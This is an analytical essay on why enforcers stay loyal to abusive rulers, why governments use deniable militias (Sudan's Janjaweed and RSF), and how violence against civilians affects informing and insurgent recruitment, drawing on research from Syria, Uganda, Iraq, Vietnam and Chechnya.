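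## Shared guilt as a tie between enforcers and rulers

Atrocities may tie the enforcers who commit them to their ruler, because a soldier who has massacred villagers has more to fear from a new government than one who has only guarded a bridge. He may go on serving a ruler who pays him badly, and some rulers may order atrocities partly for this reason. Shared guilt makes soldiers afraid of what outsiders will do to them, unlike the bonding that Cohen attributes to gang rape, which makes recruits depend on one another.

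### When an enforcer leaves

An enforcer defects when

N − g × S > V

N is the value to an enforcer of life under a new government that leaves him alone, g is the chance that it punishes him, S is the severity of the punishment, and V is what he gets by staying. In an invented example, N is 60, S is 80 and V is 40.

| Soldier | Chance of punishment | Value of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has committed no crime | 0% | 60 | Leaves |
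| Guilty, no amnesty | 50% | 20 | Stays |
| Guilty, amnesty he half believes | 30% | 36 | Stays |
| Guilty, amnesty he fully believes | 10% | 52 | Leaves |

The third soldier thinks the new government is equally likely to honour the amnesty or break it. He puts his chance of punishment at 10 per cent if the amnesty holds and 50 per cent if it doesn't. He would leave only if he were at least 63 per cent sure that it would hold, so he stays. A rebel leader with a record of killing prisoners may therefore gain little from offering an amnesty.

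A guilty man who stays until the government falls ends up with only 20, a risk the table leaves out. Suppose the rebels go easier on those who defect early, so that leaving now is worth 32 to him. He then stays only while he thinks the chance of collapse is below 40 per cent. Guilt can therefore hold a force together for years and then stop working within days, because each desertion makes collapse look more likely to those who remain.

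Wanting the government to survive is also a weaker motive to fight than it seems. One soldier's fighting hardly affects the outcome, so a guilty soldier may hope that others will keep fighting while he flees abroad.

### "Blood cement" in the SS

Leo Alexander was an American physician who served with the war crimes prosecutors at Nuremberg in 1946 and 1947. In *Medical Science Under Dictatorship* (1949), he wrote that the SS made members it suspected of disloyalty clear themselves by taking part in a crime that would tie them irrevocably to the organization. He said the SS had a word for this, which he translated as "blood-cement". He cited no document for the word, and he repeated only as hearsay that Hitler had found it in a book on Genghis Khan.

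Alexander's evidence is the cases of two doctors. Karl Gebhardt had treated the SS general Reinhard Heydrich without sulfonamide drugs, and came under suspicion after Heydrich died of an infected wound. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told Gebhardt that he could clear himself only by a large experiment on prisoners. Gebhardt and his colleagues then infected young women from the Polish resistance with gas gangrene, and some of them died. The other doctor, Sigmund Rascher, had lost access to a Munich institute because he was suspected of Communist sympathies. According to Alexander, Rascher was then ready to do anything to regain the party's acceptance, and he went on to perform lethal experiments at Dachau.

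Both men committed crimes because they feared their own side. Gebhardt also had a more direct motive, since a finding that sulfonamides did not work would have excused his treatment of Heydrich. Neither case shows a man who wanted to leave but stayed because of what he had done, which the theory requires. Alexander was more cautious in another article that year, *Destructive and Self-Destructive Trends in Criminalized Society*, where he wrote that the SS committed some murders "possibly" to harden its men and tie them to the organisation.

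That article also quotes a speech that may be better evidence than the two doctors. In October 1943 Himmler spoke frankly to his generals about the extermination of the Jews, and added that they would never speak of it in public. Alexander thought the speech reflected a belief that killing makes men strong. But it also meant that no general in the room could later plead ignorance, though the quoted passages do not show that Himmler intended this.

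Alexander's material also suggests that the tie has a weakness, because every accomplice is a potential witness. When the SS investigated Koch, a camp commander, the camp doctor Waldemar Hoven poisoned several imprisoned SS men who might have testified against him. Accomplices' fear of one another would explain such killings more simply than Alexander's own explanation, a law of psychology by which destructive urges turn inward.

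### A model and a survey from Uganda

The most direct research concerns rebels. The Lord's Resistance Army, led by Joseph Kony, abducted thousands of young people in northern Uganda. In *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, Beber and Blattman (2013) model a rebel leader who chooses between adults and children and decides how much to reward or punish them. A recruit compares staying with what he expects if he escapes. The leader rarely controls the territory an escapee would return to, so he tries to make the recruit expect worse from escaping. One way is to force the recruit to commit a crime, which convinces him that nobody will take him back.

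In a survey of people who had been abducted by the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, 26 per cent said that the group had forced them to harm or kill a civilian, and 12 per cent that it had forced them to kill a relative or close friend. Commanders told those who had killed that their home communities would exile them. From 2000 the Ugandan government offered an amnesty to all but the most senior rebels. Joseph Kony, the group's leader, banned radios and kept the offer secret even from his officers. Abductees who had heard of it were told that it was a trick and that the army would kill them. Kony evidently thought that fighters would leave if they believed the offer.

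It is harder to say how much the guilt itself contributed. Younger abductees were more likely to have had to harm their families, and they also stayed longer. Those taken at 11 to 13 stayed about a year on average, compared with four and a half months for those taken at 24 to 26. But children were also easier to deceive and less likely to know where they were, and Kony's men beat or killed people who tried to escape. Any of these could explain the longer stays.

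There is even less research on state forces. The formal model in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* implies that a competent army often has little reason to save a ruler, because it can expect to survive his fall. It becomes loyal only when the opposition is radical enough to threaten everyone in the regime. Guilt could create the same kind of threat, but in this model the threat comes from the opposition's aims. *Disaggregating Defection* finds statistically that nonviolent campaigns are more likely than violent ones to set off large shifts of loyalty, though only for certain kinds of disloyalty. It accounts for what security forces stand to lose by repressing, fighting or leaving, but it doesn't compare guilty soldiers with innocent ones. Nobody appears to have published a proper test, which would follow both groups in the same army after the same offer of amnesty.

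### Syria from 2011 to 2024

Syria allows a rougher test, because the same army held together after 2011 and dissolved in 2024. When protests began in 2011, President Bashar al-Assad's forces put them down violently. Up to 3,000 officers, mostly Sunni Muslims, left that year, but *Strength in Weakness* (Khaddour 2016) found that their departure did little harm to the army's cohesion. Five years later, 11 of its 12 divisions were still intact. By then, militias fighting for Assad had committed grave abuses in places like Houla and Tremseh. The army's cohesion alongside these abuses is what one would expect if guilt holds a force together.

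Assad's army collapsed in 12 days. Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began advancing on Aleppo on 27 November 2024, and Assad had fled by 8 December. New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad’s Army* estimates that there were 20,000 to 30,000 attackers and at least 60,000 soldiers in the army. Some elite troops fought hard near Hama. But Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, notes that even loyalist units did not defend Damascus or, apparently, the coast, where Assad's own Alawite sect is strongest.

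After 13 years of war, in which soldiers had looted as well as killed, the army had far more to answer for than in 2011, so guilt cannot have been enough to make it fight. The value of staying and the odds of survival had changed. In the terms of the example, the chance of collapse had passed 40 per cent. Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had saved Assad before, and Sayigh suggests that the senior command gave up once it sensed that he could no longer call on them.

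Guilt also ties enforcers to whoever will protect them, who may not be the current ruler. Sayigh notes that the armies of Egypt in 2011 and of Algeria and Sudan in 2019 removed their presidents and kept their own position. Officers who can do this need not fear a new government's courts. Sayigh argues that Syria's commanders lacked the independence to take power themselves, so the guiltiest could only fight, hide, go into exile or make a deal.

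### Sect, pay and fear of superiors

Shared sect is one of several rivals to guilt as an explanation of why the army held together for so long. Before 2011, Alawites, who make up about a tenth of the population, held 80 per cent of officer posts, according to War on the Rocks. Fefer (2025), in *Regime Change and Minority Risks*, argues that many Alawites supported the Assads less for privileges than out of fear, which the regime encouraged, that any alternative would be worse. This explains why the officers who left in 2011 were mostly Sunni, but not why more than 30,000 young Alawite men on the coast were evading the draft by the end.

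Sect and guilt are hard to separate because opponents may hold a whole community responsible for what some of its members did. Guilt gives a man more reason to stay only if it makes him more likely to be punished than an innocent man. If the rebels mean to punish Alawites in general, an innocent Alawite has almost as much reason to stay as a torturer. A ruler can therefore bind people who have harmed nobody if others commit atrocities in their name.

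Pay fits the timing better. According to Khaddour, a regular soldier earned about US$80 a month in 2016. By 2024 one conscript was receiving US$40, according to Ynet's *Corruption and dependence on Iran and Hezbollah*, and soldiers walking home on 8 December said their last salary was worth little more than US$20. Officers had other reasons to stay. The army had settled each division in its own district, where commanders ran private fiefdoms and officers had their housing and careers. Khaddour found that divisions held out much better in these districts than elsewhere.

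Fear of superiors kept some men at their posts. The conscript paid US$40 had deserted once, spent 52 days in prison and gone back to the front. On 28 November 2024 an intelligence document threatened severe punishment for officers who failed to fight. But such threats work only while someone is there to carry them out. East of Aleppo, more than 6,000 troops scattered when their commander could not be found. A soldier near Damascus woke on 8 December to find a rebel standing over him and all his officers gone. The rebel gave him food and money and told him to go home to his family.

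Falling pay, absent commanders and lost allies explain the collapse reasonably well, even if guilt played no part. Guilt may have delayed it, since an army with less to fear might have broken up in 2012, but the Syrian evidence is not enough to tell. Also, most of the soldiers who have described the last days were conscripts, who probably had less to answer for than the men who ran the prisons.

### What the rebels promised

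The rebels tried to make it safer for Assad's forces to leave. On 29 November, as they entered Aleppo, their leader promised that anyone who laid down arms would be "safe", according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Two days later they offered safe passage to officers who defected (Enab Baladi's *Syrian opposition sends messages to SDF and regime* (2024)), and later that week they appealed to Alawites as a community. In Aleppo, while fighting continued further south, they announced an amnesty for members of the army and security services who defected and handed in their weapons, according to Views Bangladesh. Assad responded with a 50 per cent pay rise that excluded conscripts (The New Arab's *Assad raises army salaries as rebels call on Alawis to defect* (2024)), which would add US$10 to a salary of US$20.

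These promises cannot have started the rout, because the army had abandoned more than 40 miles of front before the rebels made them, but they may have sped up what followed. Opposition forces announced a general amnesty for all conscripts on 9 December, after Assad had gone, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Opposition Forces in Syria Announce a General Amnesty for All Conscripted Soldiers* (2024) reported. The new authorities later extended it to all former soldiers who had not committed crimes against humanity, according to Rudaw's *We all make mistakes*.

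That exception is defensible, but it leaves the tie intact for the guiltiest, whom it is supposed to bind most strongly. An amnesty wide enough to include them has its own drawbacks. Syria's new government has worked with Saqr, a figure from the old regime, to win over Alawites, and former fighters have given it intelligence and led it to hidden weapons. Modern Diplomacy's *Syria’s New Leaders Court Alawite Loyalty After Deadly Backlash* (2025) reports that the policy risks alienating Sunnis who suffered under Assad, and that rights groups think such opaque amnesties weaken the courts.

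Later events showed that enforcers had been right to doubt the promises. Fefer reports that the authorities held thousands of former officers for months without trial. In March 2025, after a failed uprising in an Alawite town, government-affiliated forces killed nearly 1,500 civilians along the coast, according to The Jerusalem Post. Many of the dead had presumably never served Assad as enforcers. Alawites on the coast who refuse to disarm point out that other armed groups have kept their weapons. When future rebel leaders offer an amnesty, soldiers may trust it less because of what happened in Syria.

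### Guilt that drives people out

An order to commit an atrocity can also split a force, because it gives members who are still innocent a last chance to leave before they share the guilt. Suppose a soldier who has done nothing wrong thinks the government has a 30 per cent chance of falling. Leaving is worth 60 to him, as before. He is paid well enough that staying is worth 65 if the government survives, and it is worth 60 if the government falls. Staying is therefore worth 63.5 on average, so he stays. Then his commander orders him to fire on a crowd. If he obeys and the government falls, he is left with 20. Staying and obeying is now worth only 51.5 on average, so he does better to desert before he fires.

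The Sunni officers who left in 2011 may have reasoned this way, but they may also have just refused to shoot people like themselves. Kony's commanders avoided the problem by making recruits take part in violence soon after capturing them, when the recruits had little chance to run. An army that recruits volunteers or lets its soldiers go home on leave cannot easily do the same.

Such departures also make guilt look more powerful than it is. If the reluctant leave and the willing stay, the units that have killed the most will also be the most loyal, even if the killing did not make them loyal. This could explain Khaddour's finding that the army stayed cohesive after the defections.

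### Guilt and machine enforcers

Making a drone kill does not tie it to a ruler, because a drone cannot fear punishment under the next government. Anyone who controls it can use it, including rebels who capture its base. The ruler still needs the loyalty of the people who command, operate and repair it, and guilt can bind some of them. An officer who authorises strikes on civilians has as much to fear from a tribunal as one who leads a massacre on foot, and perhaps more if the system logs his name beside each strike. A mechanic who services the aircraft may expect no punishment, so guilt would give him no reason to stay. If machines replace most of the soldiers, the ruler's opponents have fewer people to win over, and may find it easier to pardon a few dozen technicians than an army.

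## Militias and deniable violence

Shared guilt ties enforcers to a ruler, but it also implicates him in their crimes. A ruler who wants the violence without the blame may prefer enforcers he can disown. Many governments therefore work with pro-government militias, armed groups that side with the government but are outside the regular army and police.

In a 2016 briefing paper for the German development institute IDOS, Sabine Carey and Neil Mitchell give four reasons why a government that has an army would use militias. Militias cost less to recruit, train and arm. Their members often come from the area and know who the insurgents are. They can move faster than troops who have to follow a strict chain of command. And because militias are outside that chain, the government can deny responsibility for what they do.

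The military advantages may be smaller than they seem. A review by Carey, Mitchell and Adam Scharpf of counterinsurgency wars between 1950 and 2005, summarised on Sabine Carey's website, found that local militias neither shortened the wars nor made a government victory more likely. Governments may turn to militias mainly in wars that are already going badly, which would hide some of the benefit. But deniability can still be useful to a government even if the militia fights no better than the army.

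### How deniability works

Plausible deniability is a ruler's ability to disown violence credibly because his link to those who did it is hidden or informal. Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell (2015), in *Governments, Informal Links to Militias, and Accountability*, point out that holding a government to account requires information about who was responsible and somebody willing to punish it. A ruler can obscure his responsibility by arming a militia without acknowledging it. When the militia kills civilians, he says that he cannot control it, which is believable because rulers often cannot control the militias they arm.

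The denial has to convince whoever can punish the ruler, which may mean voters, foreign donors or judges. In 1991 the United States and other donors pressed Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, to legalise opposition parties. Kenya held elections the next year, but hit squads, party youth wings and traditional leaders took over the violence against the government's critics. Donors may accept a denial readily, because, as Carey and colleagues note, a government with strategic reasons to support a repressive ally can defend its aid by pointing to the ally's poor control of its militias.

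Judges need more proof of responsibility for militia violence than donors do. In 2013 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted two Serbian security officials of crimes by militias in the wars of the 1990s. It found that they had aided the groups, but not that they had planned or ordered the crimes. Appeals judges later ordered a retrial, which ended in convictions, so deniability protected the two men for only some years.

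Documents, witnesses or the militia itself can reveal a government's link to a militia. Sudan's government denied supporting the Janjaweed, the Arab militias that attacked villages in the western region of Darfur. Human Rights Watch's *Sudan new Darfur documents* (2004) describes official papers that called for "provisions and ammunition" for Janjaweed leaders and camps, and one that ordered "all security units" in the area to tolerate the activities of the Janjaweed leader Musa Hilal. Human Rights Watch's *Darfur Documents Confirm Government Policy of Militia Support* (2004) reports that hundreds of witnesses and victims had also described close coordination between the militias and government forces.

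Hilal said that he had acted on government orders, and militia leaders like him asked for more official status, as the research group Small Arms Survey reported in *Remote-control breakdown* (2017). A militia leader without official status has no secure claim to pay and may have to take the blame alone, so he wants recognition, which would make the government's denials useless.

### Where governments keep informal militias

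Carey and colleagues used a database of 218 informal links between governments and militias in more than 60 countries from 1981 to 2007. There was no armed conflict in 42 per cent of the country-years with such a link. A revised version of the database, in *The life, death and diversity of pro-government militias* (Carey, Mitchell and Paula, 2022), lists 504 militias between 1981 and 2014.

The 2015 study covered 3,270 country-years and allowed for riots, guerrilla attacks, civil war, income and population. It found that governments were more likely to have informal links to militias if they received more aid from democracies, and less likely if they received more aid from autocracies, which seldom punish repression. This contrast is the most persuasive part of the study, because it suggests that fear of how donors will react matters, and not just the money. If governments used militias only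 to deal with disorder, the source of their aid should make no difference. Weak democracies were about three times as likely to have such links as strong autocracies, and 1.4 times as likely as strong democracies.

Distance from the nearest democracy served as a measure of how hard a country is for donors to monitor. The estimated probability of an informal link was 20 per cent for a country with civil violence that bordered a democracy and received no democratic aid. It was over 80 per cent for a similar country that received a lot of democratic aid and was more than 1,500 kilometres from the nearest democracy, though the true figure could be as low as 50 per cent.

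The database can include only links that someone has exposed. Strong autocracies may have more militias than it shows, and weak democracies may appear to have many because their journalists find them. This could explain the difference between types of government, but it does not easily explain the result for distance, since links in remote countries would probably escape notice more often.

Pressure from abroad may change who does the killing without reducing it. The World's *Outsourced force part I* (2022) describes research by Lora DiBlasi, who argues that public condemnation of a government's abuses can lead the government to create militias.

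### Delegation or joint violence

Militias seem to make repression worse. Mitchell, Carey and Butler (2014), in *The Impact of Pro-Government Militias on Human Rights Violations*, found a higher risk of repression where governments had them. One reason they give is that militias are harder to train and control and may have private aims. The other is that governments can use militias for violence they would otherwise avoid. Either would produce the same correlation, as would governments recruiting militias for repression they were already planning.

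*Do States Delegate Shameful Violence to Militias?* (Cohen and Nordås 2015) challenges the second reason. Rape is among the most widely condemned acts of war, so a government that delegates its most shameful violence to militias should delegate rape first, and its own forces should then commit less of it. The paper covered all states and pro-government militias in armed conflicts from 1989 to 2009, and found that state forces committed sexual violence alongside militias. Reports of sexual violence by state forces increased in the years after a militia was first reported to have committed it. An earlier paper on Africa, *Why Do Militias Attack Civilians?* (Nordås and Cohen 2012), found that the state was also a reported perpetrator in every case where a militia was.

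Militias that had recruited children or received state training committed more sexual violence. The finding on training fits poorly with the delegation account, since a government that wants to disown a militia would do better not to train it. Cohen and Nordås suggest that rape spreads between armed groups as what Wood calls a practice, meaning violence that commanders tolerate but do not order.

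Carey and colleagues reply that delegating violence to a militia does not require the army to stop its own abuses. They argue that the government and the militia work together, and the militia draws the blame. They cite a report that in 2011 Syria's rulers recruited prisoners into the Shabiha, a militia that could be blamed for atrocities, while regular forces also kept committing abuses. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because continued abuse by the army no longer counts against it.

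The test of substitution also has weaknesses. Reports of rape by a militia may bring investigators who then discover abuses by the army, which would make the army's conduct seem to worsen. Rape may also be a poor measure of the violence governments delegate if soldiers usually commit it without orders. Cohen and Nordås's findings are therefore strong evidence against the idea that militias commit abuses in the army's place, but weaker evidence against the idea that governments use militias to obscure who is to blame.

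*The Blame Game* (2026), a University of Washington dissertation, offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. It argues that uniformed troops are better at coercing civilians, because their violence sends a clearer message, but expose the government to more blame. Governments would therefore tend to use militias where outsiders are watching and troops where military needs are more urgent.

In Colombia between 1997 and 2006, militias committed a larger share of the violence against civilians where people in surrounding areas had better access to radio news. The effect was stronger if those people had voted for the government, and it disappeared where insurgents posed a more serious threat. In a survey experiment, Colombians were less likely to hold the state responsible for violence by a militia than for the same violence by regular forces. Telling them more about the militias did not change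 this, so a state can apparently deny responsibility successfully even to people who know a good deal about the militias.

### The price of a hidden link

Almost anything a ruler does to control a militia creates evidence that he controls it. Written orders show what he wanted, a payroll shows whom he employed, and by court-martialing fighters he would admit that they were under his authority. The better he hides the link, the less he can do to stop the fighters from pursuing private aims. PeaceLab's *The promises and perils of pro government militias in armed conflicts* (2021) argues that militia members know they are unlikely to be punished and use their position for their own goals.

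Weak control over a militia can cancel the benefit of deniability. Suppose donors withhold US$10 million from a government for each massacre they trace to it. If the army commits four massacres and donors trace them all, the government loses US$40 million. If a militia commits four and donors trace only half, the government loses US$20 million. But if weak control lets the militia commit eight, and donors still trace half, the government again loses US$40 million. The militia could also become strong enough to turn on the government.

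### Sudan, from the Janjaweed to the Rapid Support Forces

Sudanese governments have used militias against rebels since the 1980s. Politicians in Khartoum doubted that the army could win civil wars, and thought some of its units were too close ethnically to the rebels. Militias also seemed cheap because they could live on plunder.

When non-Arab groups in Darfur rebelled in 2003, President Omar al-Bashir's government recruited landless Arab camel herders, who were already in conflict over land with communities accused of backing the rebels. These recruits became the core of the Janjaweed. *The Republic of Kadamol* (Craze and Makawi, 2025) reports that some 300,000 people had died from violence, hunger and disease by 2005. The herders gained territory. Human Rights Watch's *Darfur militia leader implicates Khartoum* (2005) reports that former neighbours told women who tried to return to their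 farmland that it now belonged to the militia leader Musa Hilal.

One of the younger commanders was Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemeti. In 2006 Bashir assigned him to counter a rebel offensive in North Darfur. Hemeti used the campaign to hunt for a commander who had stolen some of his camels three years earlier, and when he could not find the herd, he called in air strikes.

Sudan's government repeatedly renamed its militias, moving fighters into the Border Guards and later into the Central Reserve Police. It did this partly to shield forces whose old names had become associated with crimes. The new names also confused foreign officials about which irregular groups had to disarm under a 2005 peace agreement with southern rebels.

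Renaming the militias did not improve the government's control over them. Militia leaders demanded more money and better posts, and their men fought one another and sometimes the army. Hemeti rebelled for six months, and then in 2008 the government made him security adviser to the governor of South Darfur. Other commanders could conclude that the government rewarded rebellion. By 2013 most of the violence in Darfur came from fighting among Arab communities that all relied on militias.

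Bashir created the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) that year because he wanted to regain control and feared a coup by his own generals. The first recruits came from the most disloyal of the Border Guards. The government retrained them in central Sudan and sent them to South Kordofan, expecting to control them better away from home. They abused civilians there as well, and in 2014 the government had to move most of them back to Darfur.

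By then the government cared less about denying the link. In May 2014 it arrested Sadiq al-Mahdi for criticising the RSF's abuses, though he had himself used militias as prime minister in the 1980s. In 2017 Bashir placed the force directly under his office, with Hemeti in command. This fits another finding of *Risk Mitigation, Regime Security, and Militias* (Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell, 2016), that governments also use openly recognised militias to guard against coups by unreliable regular forces. Army officials had been warning since 2013 that the RSF might turn against the government.

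Hemeti also found money abroad. From 2015 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) hired Sudanese fighters for their war in Yemen. RSF men earned US$22,000 for six months there and about US$10,000 more when they came home. Craze and Makawi think this work and Sudanese state funds mattered much more to the RSF's budget than the gold mines Hemeti controlled. They write that the UAE later replaced the Sudanese state as his main backer, though the UAE denies giving military aid.

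In April 2019 Hemeti joined the army in overthrowing Bashir, whom the RSF was supposed to protect. The generals then set aside a law that had placed the RSF under army command, leaving it answerable only to the vacant presidency. In October 2021 the army and the RSF together removed the government that was meant to lead the country to civilian rule. During later negotiations the army demanded that the RSF quickly merge into it, which would have ended Hemeti's power. In April 2023 the two forces went to war in Khartoum. Who started the fighting is disputed.

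Sudan's war has killed nearly 60,000 people and displaced about 13 million, according to ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan’s war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026). Africanews' *Surrounded by militias Sudanese fear endless cycle of war* (2026) cites some estimates of more than 200,000 deaths. The army retook Khartoum in 2025. Hendawi's *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (2026) reported that in late November 2026 the army was advancing slowly in the west while the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) made small gains in the south-east.

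Senior RSF commanders change sides almost every week and take hundreds of fighters with them. Some of them fought in Darfur, where the United States has accused the RSF of genocide, so fear of punishment has not kept them loyal. The army first offered an amnesty days after the war began, but defections sped up only this year, as the RSF lost ground. The army also takes defectors into its ranks, which probably reassures them more than Syria's rebels could reassure Assad's officers. Many Sudanese fear that these men will never face trial.

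Sudan's army now depends on a new coalition of militias. Africanews describes fighters, some no older than 15, driving around Khartoum in pickup trucks fitted with missiles. It quotes a Sudanese writer who thinks it is "only a matter of time" before the groups turn on each other.

### Could a software error serve as an excuse?

A ruler who blames a militia for a killing can admit that it was deliberate, because he denies that the killers were his. He could rarely deny owning an autonomous weapon, so if his drone killed a family, he would have to deny that anybody intended it, for example by blaming a software fault.

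The excuse might cause him fewer problems than a militia would, because software cannot demand a government post, sell its services abroad or march on the capital. Software also cannot testify as Hilal did, but engineers can, and target lists and logs may record what somebody chose. The government would normally hold those records, just as Sudanese officials held the directives on the Janjaweed until Human Rights Watch obtained them.

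The Colombian experiment suggests that people blame a government less when someone outside its regular forces does the killing. But a militia is made up of people who can be blamed, and experiments on machine errors are needed to find out whether the public would blame a program in the same way. Blaming the program should also become less convincing each time a ruler does it, because once he knows that a setting has led to the wrong people being killed and leaves it unchanged, any further deaths are abuse that he tolerates.

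## How abuse loses civilian cooperation and helps armed opponents

Even if a ruler persuades donors that he was not responsible for a killing, he may lose the help of the people who saw it. If soldiers beat a farmer's brother, the farmer may stop telling them who passed through the village at night, and may hide part of his harvest from the tax collector. He may also let a rebel sleep in his home, and his brother may join the rebels.

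Silence is the safest of these responses. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) points out that when a government harms civilians, they can punish it just by not informing, which most people do anyway. To punish insurgents, they have to inform, and in Iraq insurgents would almost certainly torture and kill an informer they caught. Joining an armed group is also very dangerous, so one would expect an abusive government to lose information at once and its opponents to gain recruits more slowly.

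### Fewer tips and more attacks in Iraq

Shaver and Shapiro obtained declassified weekly counts of the tips that Iraqis gave to the American-led Coalition and the Iraqi government in 13 provinces over 60 weeks from June 2007. A province produced about 0.8 fewer tips the next week for each civilian the Coalition killed, and about 0.5 more for each civilian the insurgents killed. An average province supplied roughly 20 tips a week, so the Coalition could expect to lose about a fifth of the next week's tips if it killed five civilians there. Single tips often led to raids that captured weapons and prominent insurgents.

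In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro used weekly figures for Iraq's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009 to examine whether insurgents attacked more often after Coalition forces killed civilians. Soldiers tend to kill more civilians where there is more fighting, so a simple correlation between killings and attacks would prove little. Condra and Shapiro therefore relied on the role of chance in civilian deaths, since a stray bullet may hit a person or an empty room. The number of attacks in a district one week strongly predicted the number the next week (a correlation of 0.95), but the number of civilians killed by the Coalition barely predicted the next week's killings (0.04).

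Among districts with similar recent histories of attacks, each civilian the Coalition killed was followed by about 0.16 extra attacks per 100,000 residents in the next week. The median incident killed two people, which implies about 0.9 extra attacks in a district of average size. The increase lasted two to five weeks. Killings by insurgents seemed to reduce attacks, but this result was weaker.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A regression in the same article estimates it at 0.0027 attacks per 100,000 residents, about a sixtieth of the other estimate. The two methods use different samples, but the gap is so large that the figure of 0.9 attacks is at best a rough guide.

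Shootings and roadside bombings increased after Coalition killings, while attacks with rockets and similar weapons fell. Neighbours are more likely to notice someone burying a bomb by the road than someone firing a rocket from far away. New recruits could have fired rockets too, so the pattern suggests that violence rose mainly because fewer neighbours reported insurgents.

### Recruits and taxes in Vietnam

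The best evidence on recruitment comes from the rounding of scores in an American computer program, which Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, discovered in the records of the Vietnam War. The program combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, and rounded it to a whole number before printing it. Air Force planners used the rounded score as one factor in choosing where to bomb. They were therefore more likely to bomb a hamlet that scored 2.49, which was rounded to 2, than one that scored 2.51, which was rounded to 3, though the two were almost equally secure.

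Comparing hamlets just below and just above the rounding points comes close to an experiment. In a 1969 trial, staff calculated the scores but did not circulate them, and the two groups did not differ. Dell and Querubin used the later differences to estimate what happened when a hamlet went from no bombing to the average amount.

| Outcome | Change in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The village has a communist guerrilla squad | +27 |
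| The communists' political organisation is active | +25 |
| Communists attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Residents have access to a primary school | −16 |
| Residents take part in non-communist organisations | −13 |

The guerrilla squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village itself, so the first result does not just reflect communist troops moving in from elsewhere. Bombing one village also did not seem to frighten its neighbours into abandoning the communists. The government's loss of tax revenue is harder to interpret, because residents may have refused to pay or collectors may have been afraid to come.

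Bombing also made further bombing more likely. When air strikes worsened security in a hamlet, its score fell the next quarter, and planners treated the lower score as a reason to bomb it again.

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between a US Army command and a Marine command. The Army relied on heavy firepower, while the Marines placed small units in villages and paid for local projects. Communists attacked less on the Marines' side, and residents there thought better of the South Vietnamese government. This comparison is weaker because the Army and the Marines may have differed in other ways.

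Any effect of abuse on recruitment should appear over months more than weeks. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, cited in Dell and Querubin) found that civilian deaths caused by counterinsurgents were associated with more insurgent violence over six weeks to six months in Afghanistan, but not in Iraq. Abuse may therefore lose a government information in one war, and in another also create recruits for its opponents.

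### What recruits say

In 2017 the UN Development Programme (UNDP) published a study based on interviews with 718 young people in Africa. Of these, 495 had volunteered for groups such as al-Shabaab and Boko Haram, according to Global Issues' *Gov't Actions, Not Religion, 'Tipping Point' for African Youths Joining Violent Extremism* (2017). For 71 per cent of the recruits, a government action prompted the final decision to join. They most often named the killing or arrest of a relative or friend (UN News, 2017).

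A larger study, UNDP's *Journey to Extremism in Africa* (2023), drew on nearly 2,200 people in eight countries. About 48 per cent of the volunteers described a particular event that led them to join, and 71 per cent of those cited human rights abuses, according to Global Issues' *Lack of jobs, the main driver of violent extremism in sub-Saharan Africa* (2023). Those citing abuses were about a third of all volunteers, so this figure has a different meaning from the earlier 71 per cent. DevelopmentAid says the abuses were "often" committed by state security forces. A quarter of the volunteers gave unemployment as their main reason.

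Such figures cannot show how much abuse increases recruitment, because they leave out people who suffered abuse and did not join. For example, 100 of a district's 1,000 young men might join an armed group, 71 of them after soldiers arrested a relative. If 710 of the 1,000 had a relative arrested, then one man in ten joined whether or not his family had suffered, and the arrests made no difference. If only 200 had a relative arrested, then 36 per cent of those men joined, compared with 4 per cent of the rest. The 2023 study included interviews with people from similar backgrounds who had not joined, but the 71 per cent describes only recruits. Former fighters may also prefer to say that they joined because of a brother's arrest rather than because they needed money.

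Between 1964 and 1968, the American research organisation RAND questioned 2,400 communist defectors and prisoners in Vietnam. According to Dell and Querubin, those who had volunteered were significantly more likely to report grievances against the government than men the communists had drafted. Common grievances were false accusations and the killing or rape of a relative by government forces. Volunteers were also more likely to have been in economic hardship, so the interviews do not isolate the effect of abuse.

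### Why attacks fell in Chechnya

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Russia's second war in Chechnya. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) covers 159 artillery strikes that killed at least 265 people in towns and villages between June 2000 and December 2005. Lyall matched each place that was hit with a similar one that was not, and counted insurgent attacks in both during the 90 days before and after the strike.

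Attacks fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.50 in the places that were shelled, and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. Lyall attributes the difference, a reduction of about 24 per cent, to the shelling. The comparison is fairly convincing because the Russians seem to have chosen their targets almost at random. One of their two bases, Shali, fired 71 per cent of the strikes under a doctrine that called for shelling at irregular times and places to keep insurgents from moving freely. Most of the strikes from the other base, Khankala, resulted from drunkenness or accidents.

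Grief and anger need not lead to attacks. Lyall suggests that villagers may blame the insurgents for drawing fire and respond by pressing them to stop, siding with the government or forming a militia to keep them out. Insurgents who depend on villagers for food and shelter can't ignore this pressure. Shelling also shows that the insurgents can't protect anyone, which removes a reason for joining them. But a man may also join because staying neutral no longer keeps him safe. Which reaction prevails probably depends on whether the insurgents look able to survive.

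An insurgent group can carry out fewer attacks near a village while gaining recruits from it. Siroky, in *Random or Retributive?*, argues that earlier studies showed a reduction in attacks only in the places hit and only in the short term, and that random violence should be distinguished from retaliation against a particular community. Lyall thinks it unlikely that insurgents moved elsewhere, because most were organised by village and could not predict where the Russians would shell next. But 90 days may be too short to detect men who leave to join a group and return to fight a year later.

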